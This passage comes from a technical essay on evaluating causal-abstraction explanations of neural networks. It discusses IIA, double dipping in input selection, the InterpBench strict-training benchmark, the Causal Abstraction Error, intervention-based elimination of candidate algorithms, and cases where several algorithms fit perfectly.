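The researchers compared the resulting probabilities with Gemma's, using a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The full algorithm scored 0.95 on average. An algorithm that always picked position $i_P$ scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every statement the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the full algorithm's score to 0.85, so the full algorithm matches Gemma well partly because it represents how imprecisely Gemma encodes position. Each distribution in the comparison was an average over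 150 swaps, so the 0.95 doesn't show how well the algorithm predicts a single swap.

### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

A researcher who selects inputs because their swaps match will get a high score on those swaps. The search in *Bucketing the Good Apples* accepts only groups with at least 98% of the possible links, so IIA on the same swaps must be at least 98%. The figure of about 98% for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities is therefore weak evidence by itself. More useful evidence is the group's size, whether a simple rule describes it, and how it performs on new data.

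Statisticians call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a treatment has no overall effect on how often neurons fire. When the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the less active ones seem to respond by becoming more active. Some of those neurons probably had low readings by chance, and their readings would have risen without the treatment.

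A simulation in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* shows how much test accuracy can be inflated when the test samples are used to choose which measurements to keep. It divided 160 samples, each with 20,000 random measurements, into two arbitrary classes, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Choosing the most promising measurements using all the data, including the test samples, gave a test accuracy of 91%. When only the training samples were used to choose them, accuracy was between 45% and 56%.

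Independent random failures would almost never produce groups as large as those in the 2020 study, but real failures are not independent. A swap with no effect can produce very large groups, and a researcher can also try several locations, thresholds and algorithms.

Asiaee's correction for reporting the best of many alignments could also apply to groups of inputs. But 512 prompts have $2^{512}$ possible groups, so for the same number of swaps, the correction would make the margin of error about ten times wider. It is more efficient to fix the rule for choosing inputs and then test it on new ones.

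The classifiers in *Bucketing the Good Apples* provide part of such a test. In the logic task, the researchers trained them on 80% of the inputs and tested them on the other 20%. High accuracy there shows that the groups follow a pattern in the activations rather than being arbitrary. But all of these inputs were already in the graph, and the search had used their swaps to assign them to groups. A stricter test would collect new inputs and sort them with the classifier before running any swaps on them.

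The logic task has only 64 inputs and no new ones to test, so the match within each group describes the whole task rather than a sample. But an algorithm that combines the groups also needs a rule for assigning inputs to them. If the only rule is a list of the inputs in each group, that list makes up much of the explanation.

A new sample can't reveal a mistake if it is restricted in the same way as the old one. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a network with two inputs, of which only the first affects the output. If the two inputs are always equal, an algorithm that uses the second input instead passes every test, even though it fails on (1, 0).

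The AND network has the same problem. If we test only the inputs (True, True) and (False, False), every swap matches, so IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%. An algorithm that matches $h_1$ to the second input and $h_2$ to the first also scores 100%, even though $h_1$ depends mainly on the first input and $h_2$ on the second. More tests on these two inputs could not distinguish the two algorithms.

A commenter on the post suggests that explanations for a narrow set of inputs should state the condition under which they hold, such as "both inputs are equal". The author replies that this would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Still, stating the condition helps other researchers find failures, because they can test inputs that break it or that change something it leaves out.

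Gur-Arieh and colleagues first tested their combined algorithm for entity binding on 15% of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, chosen from the same lists as the training data. They then lengthened the text by inserting filler sentences between the statements. The pattern stayed similar even when the text was ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first statement. A rule that relies on position for the first three statements would no longer hold.

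## Does the score recognise the right algorithm?

When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to implement a particular algorithm, IIA with linear maps scored that algorithm higher than its rival. This test requires a network whose algorithm is already known, which is not the case for any language model trained on ordinary text. Algorithms worked out by hand are a poor substitute. One of the best studied is the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the parts of that model one at a time and found that some parts outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some parts inside it. Swapping one part of the first layer, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

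Researchers have therefore built their own test cases. They have compiled programs into network weights, trained networks to contain a chosen algorithm, and planted one of several candidate algorithms in a network to see whether a test can identify it.

### Compiled and trained test cases

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. It sets the transformer's weights without training, so researchers know where the network carries out each step. They can then check whether a measure gives a good score to the original program and a bad score to an altered version.

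Gupta and colleagues object that compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, no two variables share a direction, and they use only a small portion of their activations. A method could succeed on a compiled network because everything in it is so neatly separated, and then fail on a trained one.

*InterpBench* keeps the programs but trains new transformers to carry them out. Of its 86 networks, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues used interchange intervention training, with the compiled network as the algorithm. They matched each attention head in the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the new heads should do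 nothing.

Ordinary interchange intervention training doesn't ensure this, because it only ever swaps the aligned parts. Suppose the algorithm computes $V = 3x$ and outputs $V + 2$. A network could have three hidden activations,

$$p = 3x, \qquad q = x, \qquad r = -x,$$

and output $p + q + r + 2$. Let $p$ stand for $V$. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping $p$ gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which is what the algorithm gives. This works for every pair, so IIA is 100%. But swapping $q$ changes the output from 5 to 8, although the algorithm has no place for $q$ at all.

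IIA doesn't detect the extra parts here because they cancel. If the network had only $p = 2x$ and $q = x$, swapping $p$ would give 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 instead of 14, and IIA would fall. Ordinary swaps can therefore reveal some effects from outside the alignment, but they can't show that there are none.

Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss. For each part $u$ of the network that has no counterpart in the algorithm, it swaps $u$ and penalises any departure from the right answer for the base, $y_b$:

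$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

The corresponding score, strict IIA, is the share of swaps in unaligned parts that leave the output unchanged. It would reveal the problem with the network above if the researcher swapped $q$ and $r$ separately. Swapping them together would leave the output unchanged, because they would still cancel.

The two losses can conflict. In a sweep over four tasks, giving the new loss less than half the weight of the others lowered strict IIA, and giving it more than half lowered ordinary IIA. Gupta and colleagues trained the main networks until both scores reached 100% on separate validation inputs.

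### How the networks were checked

Gupta and colleagues then measured how often swapping each part changed the output in 16 of the networks that follow compiled programs and in the indirect-object network. In 12 of these 17 networks, swapping a part outside the algorithm had no measurable effect, and in the other five it changed the output at most 9% of the time. Most parts inside the algorithm changed the output every time they were swapped.

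For comparison, versions of the 16 networks were trained without the strictness loss. These also had an IIA of 100%, but parts outside the alignment often had large effects on the output. This is direct evidence that a network can score perfectly on aligned swaps while doing computation the algorithm leaves out, and that ordinary training produces such networks without anyone designing them.

The strict networks also passed when the researchers replaced a part's activations with their average over the data, but did worse when the researchers set them to zero. In one network, half of the parts outside the algorithm changed the output at least 75% of the time when zeroed. Strict training allows such a part to add a constant, because swapping the constant for itself has no effect, whereas zeroing the part removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the installed circuits may therefore not be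 entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

These networks were trained on the same swaps that IIA counts, so a high IIA for the installed algorithm is expected. They are more useful for testing wrong algorithms and methods that search for the right parts. For example, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, another search method, on *InterpBench*, while earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown which was better. The networks are small, and each performs a single task. Their algorithms occupy whole heads and layers, so they don't test whether DAS can find a variable spread over a subspace. Gupta and colleagues list that test as future work.

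### Ten systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, from July 2026, tests the measures on ten systems, including a gas of 128 particles described by the ideal gas law, populations of predators and prey, a magnet, a gene network, two small electronic circuits, and the 6502 processor from early home computers. For each system, the researchers wrote a high-level explanation that experts would accept and then broke it in known ways. For example, they replaced an "exclusive or" with an "or" in the explanation of a circuit that adds two numbers, and fixed one bit at zero in the explanation of the processor.

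They ran more than thirty measures on the valid and invalid pairs, scaling each to run from 0 (no error) to 1. To pass, a measure had to give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15. Many measures failed early because they could be computed for only a few systems or gave high errors to valid explanations. Measures based on matching outputs, or on decoding variables from internal states, were not reliable either.

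The paper plots IIA's precision (the share of explanations it flagged that were invalid) and recall (the share of invalid explanations it flagged) but doesn't give the values. It reports that the causal abstraction measures, which include IIA, were consistently the best at ranking invalid explanations below valid ones and could be run on the most systems.

The benchmark supports the general idea of testing explanations by intervention, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, a Tracr transformer that ranks the items in a sequence. The algorithm for this transformer has variables only for the items and their ranks, so it has no internal variables.

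### Six explanations that are wrong by design

The researchers also built six small cases in which the wrong explanation gives the right output in normal operation. They ran every measure 100 times on the valid and the invalid version of each case and tested whether the scores differed. IIA scores differed between the versions in only two of the six cases.

The appendix gives the equations, so we can also calculate by hand what swaps should show. The last column of the table gives these calculated results for swaps that copy a value some ordinary input produces.

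| Case | What is wrong | Detected by IIA in the benchmark | Expected from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder | An unmapped quantity can change the output | No | No |
| 2. Backup path | Two unmapped parts can change the output together | No | No |
| 3. Wrong intermediate variable | A wrong value, corrected by the next step | No | No |
| 4. Spurious mediator | The explanation adds a dependence that isn't there | Yes | Yes |
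| 5. Unreachable states | Wrong only for a value that never occurs | Yes | No |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | The explanation omits a real dependence | No | Yes |

**Effects from unmapped parts.** In the first case, the explanation predicts the final number of prey from the starting numbers of prey and predators. The system multiplies that number by $1 + \gamma r$, where $r$ is a resource that the explanation leaves out. $\gamma$ is zero only in the valid version, so the resource has no effect there. In normal runs $r$ is zero, so the factor is 1 in both versions. IIA swaps only mapped variables, so $r$ stays at zero and both versions get the same score.

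The second case has a chain from $x$ to $m$ to $y$ and two unmapped parts, $a$ and $b$. In the invalid version, $y$ is True if $m$ is True or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is True. Normally $a$ and $b$ are both False, so swapping $m$ gives the predicted output. An intervention reveals their effect on $y$ only if it changes one without the other, because changing both leaves them equal.

Strict IIA would also miss these two cases if the unmapped parts have the same value on every ordinary input, because a swap would then replace zero with zero. Detecting the effect requires setting those parts to a value they never take in normal operation. This raises the same question as the dispute over dormant paths, which is whether a route the system never uses should count against an explanation of how it normally works.

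**IIA checks only the output.** In the third case, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the wrong explanation computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. If $m$ takes its value from a source input $s$, both output $2s + 3$, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3s = 2s$, so every swap matches. IIA never compares the two values of $m$, which are 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation when $x = 1$.

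This counts as a failure only if $m$ must have the same value in both models. If the explanation's $m$ is allowed to be one and a half times the system's, the explanation is correct. Activations in a neural network usually have no natural unit, so researchers often want a score that, like IIA, is unaffected by this kind of rescaling. This is a defect when someone uses the explanation to read off an intermediate value, such as a dose or a running total.

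**Wrong dependences.** In the fourth case, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 3x + 2$ separately from $x$, so $y$ doesn't depend on $m$. The explanation wrongly computes $y$ from $m$, as $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, which gives the same value when nothing is swapped. With a base of 1 and a source of 2, swapping $m$ leaves the system's output at 5 while the explanation predicts 8, so IIA easily detects the mismatch.

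The sixth case is the reverse. In the system, $y$ depends on $m$, but the explanation derives $y$ directly from $x$. The same swap gives 8 in the system and 5 in the explanation, so IIA as usually defined should detect this mismatch too. In the benchmark it did not, and the paper gives no reason. A test that scored only the variables downstream of the swap in the explanation would miss the mismatch, because no variable in the explanation is downstream of $m$.

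The fifth case is puzzling for the opposite reason. The variable $M$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but real inputs produce only 0 and 2. The right rule outputs True when $M$ is at least 2, and the wrong rule does so when $M$ is at least 1, so they differ only when $M$ is 1. The benchmark's version of IIA copies values from real runs, which should never include 1. The researchers add noise to every variable in these cases, which might occasionally produce a 1.

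The count of two detections out of six therefore depends partly on the particular implementation. The misses in the first three cases follow from the definition, so they would recur in any implementation that keeps to it.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

The researchers propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It is close to the distance that Beckers and colleagues defined for approximate abstraction, with an average in place of the worst case:

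$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,b}\Big[D\big(\tau(N_i(b)),\; A_{\omega(i)}(b)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state. An error of 0 is perfect. To estimate it, a researcher does the following:

1. Draw how many of the algorithm's variables to change, then which ones, then a new value for each from its whole range.
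2. For each new value, draw a network state that translates to it.
3. With some probability, also overwrite the unmapped parts of the network with random noise. The algorithm stays as it is.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between the variables being scored, which can include intermediate ones.
5. Average over many draws.

A second version draws the network state first and translates it into the algorithm's terms. Both versions detected all six failures. Without the noise in step 3, both missed the hidden confounder and the backup path. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, though the gas needed more.

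The error is also a matter of degree. For the ideal gas law, it was about 0.02 when the simulated gas was thin, rose steadily as the gas became denser, and was close to 1 at high densities. Under certain conditions on how the interventions are drawn, and with a suitable distance measure, the total error across successive simplifications is at most the sum of the errors at each step. If a detailed model matches an intermediate one with an error of 0.05, and the intermediate model matches a simple one with an error of 0.03, the error between the detailed and simple models is at most 0.08.

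Unlike IIA, CAE requires the researcher to state which network states count as which value of each variable. In the AND network, the error rate depends on this choice. Suppose we set $V_1$ to True or False equally often, spread the tests evenly over the four bases, and count wrong outputs. If True means that $h_1$ is between 0.45 and 0.50 and False means that it is between 0 and 0.05, 12.5% of outputs are wrong. If True means between 0.25 and 0.75 and False means between −0.25 and 0.25, 11.25% are wrong. By comparison, swaps of $V_1$ fail 18.75% of the time. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand where these boundaries lie.

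The noise test can wrongly count against an exact abstraction. Such an abstraction can leave out a layer that lies between a variable and the output, as in the four-bit network of Geiger and colleagues, and overwriting that layer with noise would change the output. The benchmark avoids this by letting the researcher declare some parts "internal" and exempt them, as with the wires inside both electronic circuits. But the researcher could also exempt a part where noise would have revealed a mistake.

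At most two of the ten systems had any unmapped parts left to test, so most of the evidence for the noise test comes from the six small cases, which CAE's inventors designed. In the unreachable-states case, the noise made the wrong explanation harder to detect because it sometimes disturbed the valid version too. All the high-level models were deterministic. The researchers also state that CAE can't stop people from contriving an alignment that passes, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues proved exists for flexible maps. CAE checks a given algorithm and alignment more thoroughly than IIA does, but it doesn't help anyone find good ones.

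### Finding a planted algorithm among 64 candidates

A single score doesn't show whether a different algorithm would have scored as well. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start from a complete list of candidates and ask which interventions can eliminate the wrong ones.

Their networks take three handwritten digits in red or green ink as input. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise it selects the third. The network should output 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. Each digit passes through its own small network, which reduces it to one bit, and a final network computes the answer from the three bits.

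The open question is what each bit records. On the images available for observation, every large digit is red and every small one is green. A bit that is 1 for large red digits and 0 for small green ones could follow any of four rules:

| The bit is 1 if the digit is | Small and red | Large and green |
|---|---|---|
| large | 0 | 1 |
| red | 1 | 0 |
| large and red | 0 | 0 |
| large or red | 1 | 1 |

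Four rules for each of three digits make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. They agree on every observed image, so a larger sample of such images can't distinguish them. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any candidate picked from observation alone will mispredict at least 36% of the interventions that change one or two variables, for some network that fits the observations. High accuracy on these images doesn't show that a network uses the intended algorithm either. The networks that relied on colour had the highest accuracy, 100%, yet the intended algorithm mispredicted 52% of the interventions on those networks.

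Well-chosen interventions quickly show which rule a digit's bit follows. For example, when the pointer is a red 7 and the other digits are a green 3 and a red 9, the output is 1. The researcher first recolours the pointer green. If its bit records size, or "large or red", the pointer still selects the 9 and the output stays at 1. Under the other two rules, it selects the 3 and the output becomes 0. Replacing the pointer with a small red digit then distinguishes between the remaining two rules. The same method works for the other digits, although the researcher sometimes has to redirect the pointer at the same time so that a digit affects the output.

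Khanzadeh and colleagues automate this. At each step, their method runs the intervention that changes the fewest variables among those for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, then discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention. With edits to at most two variables, it never needed more than six interventions. No method could guarantee fewer, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of 64 candidates, and narrowing 64 to one by halving takes six steps. Random interventions with the same stopping rule changed about three times as many variables in total.

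The researchers had trained 20 of the 50 networks to follow one of the rules for each digit. The method recovered these planted rules for 98% of the images on which it ran. For the rest, the network departed from its planted rule on some handwriting. Whenever one of the 64 candidates was correct, every conclusion held on every allowed intervention, in more than 53,000 runs.

### When the right algorithm is not on the list

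Ten other networks followed none of the candidate algorithms. Their pointer bit correctly recorded the pointer's size, but the output depended instead on a second, hidden reading of the pointer based on colour. A probe on the bit would still have supported the intended algorithm.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also allowed swaps of the bits inside the network. With up to two changes per intervention, the method reached a wrong conclusion every time. All 64 candidates predict that flipping the pointer bit redirects the output, so the method never tests this prediction. When it flips the bit for another purpose and the output doesn't change, it wrongly treats that result as information about a different digit.

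Twenty more random interventions exposed 93% of these wrong conclusions. In a version of the study with continuous colours, a similar check exposed 69%. Plain IIA would also show a problem here. If each digit is large half the time, independently of the others, swapping the ignored pointer bit should change the output for a quarter of random pairs. The network would fail on only those pairs, so its score for that variable would be about 75% overall and 0% on output-changing pairs.

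The study's task was easier than most because each variable occupied one known bit. In an ordinary network, a researcher would first have to find the alignment, which adds uncertainty.

### Several algorithms that fit perfectly

More than one algorithm may match a network even when every swap has been tested. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could try every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three activations each, computes "exclusive or", which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True.

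They took two candidate algorithms for this function and tested every group of activations as a possible location for the variables. Each algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in several locations. They used no learned map, so the flexibility that Sutter and colleagues studied can't explain this. The researchers also worked in the other direction, looking first for parts of the network that could compute the function on their own, and then for logical steps that fitted those parts. Again they found many perfect matches.

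A hand-built network shows one way this can happen. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1. The first layer computes

- $p$, which is 1 if $a + b \geq 1$
- $q$, which is 1 if $a + b \geq 2$
- $d = a - b$

and the second layer computes

- $r$, which is 1 if $2(p - q) + d \geq 2$
- $t$, which is 1 if $2(p - q) - d \geq 3$.

The output is True if $r$ or $t$ is 1. One algorithm for the task computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", and outputs True if the first holds and the second doesn't. It passes every swap when it is aligned with $p$ and $q$. Another algorithm computes "only $a$" and "only $b$", and outputs True if either holds. When this one is aligned with $r$ and $t$, it also passes every swap.

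The two algorithms describe different stages of this network's computation, and a fuller algorithm would contain both, so they don't really conflict. Some of the multiple locations that Méloux and colleagues found may be harmless too, since a value that passes unchanged through two layers can be swapped in either. They would still count such cases as conflicts, because they define two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the algorithm or its location differs. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing when these serve different purposes or ignore different details. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed to rule out that defence, but algorithms for two stages of one computation can still both pass.

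Researchers have discussed three responses to finding that two different algorithms both score perfectly. The first is to stop looking for a single explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. By that standard, both algorithms are useful. The second is to keep looking for a single explanation but adopt stricter criteria. The third is to require several kinds of evidence together instead of relying on one score, as in the "inner interpretability" framework of Vilas and colleagues.

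Geiger and colleagues prefer explanations that predict behaviour on new inputs. That criterion can't decide between the two algorithms for "exclusive or", because the function has only four inputs and both algorithms are right on all of them. In a larger network, one of two algorithms with equal scores may keep its score on a new kind of input while the other's score falls.
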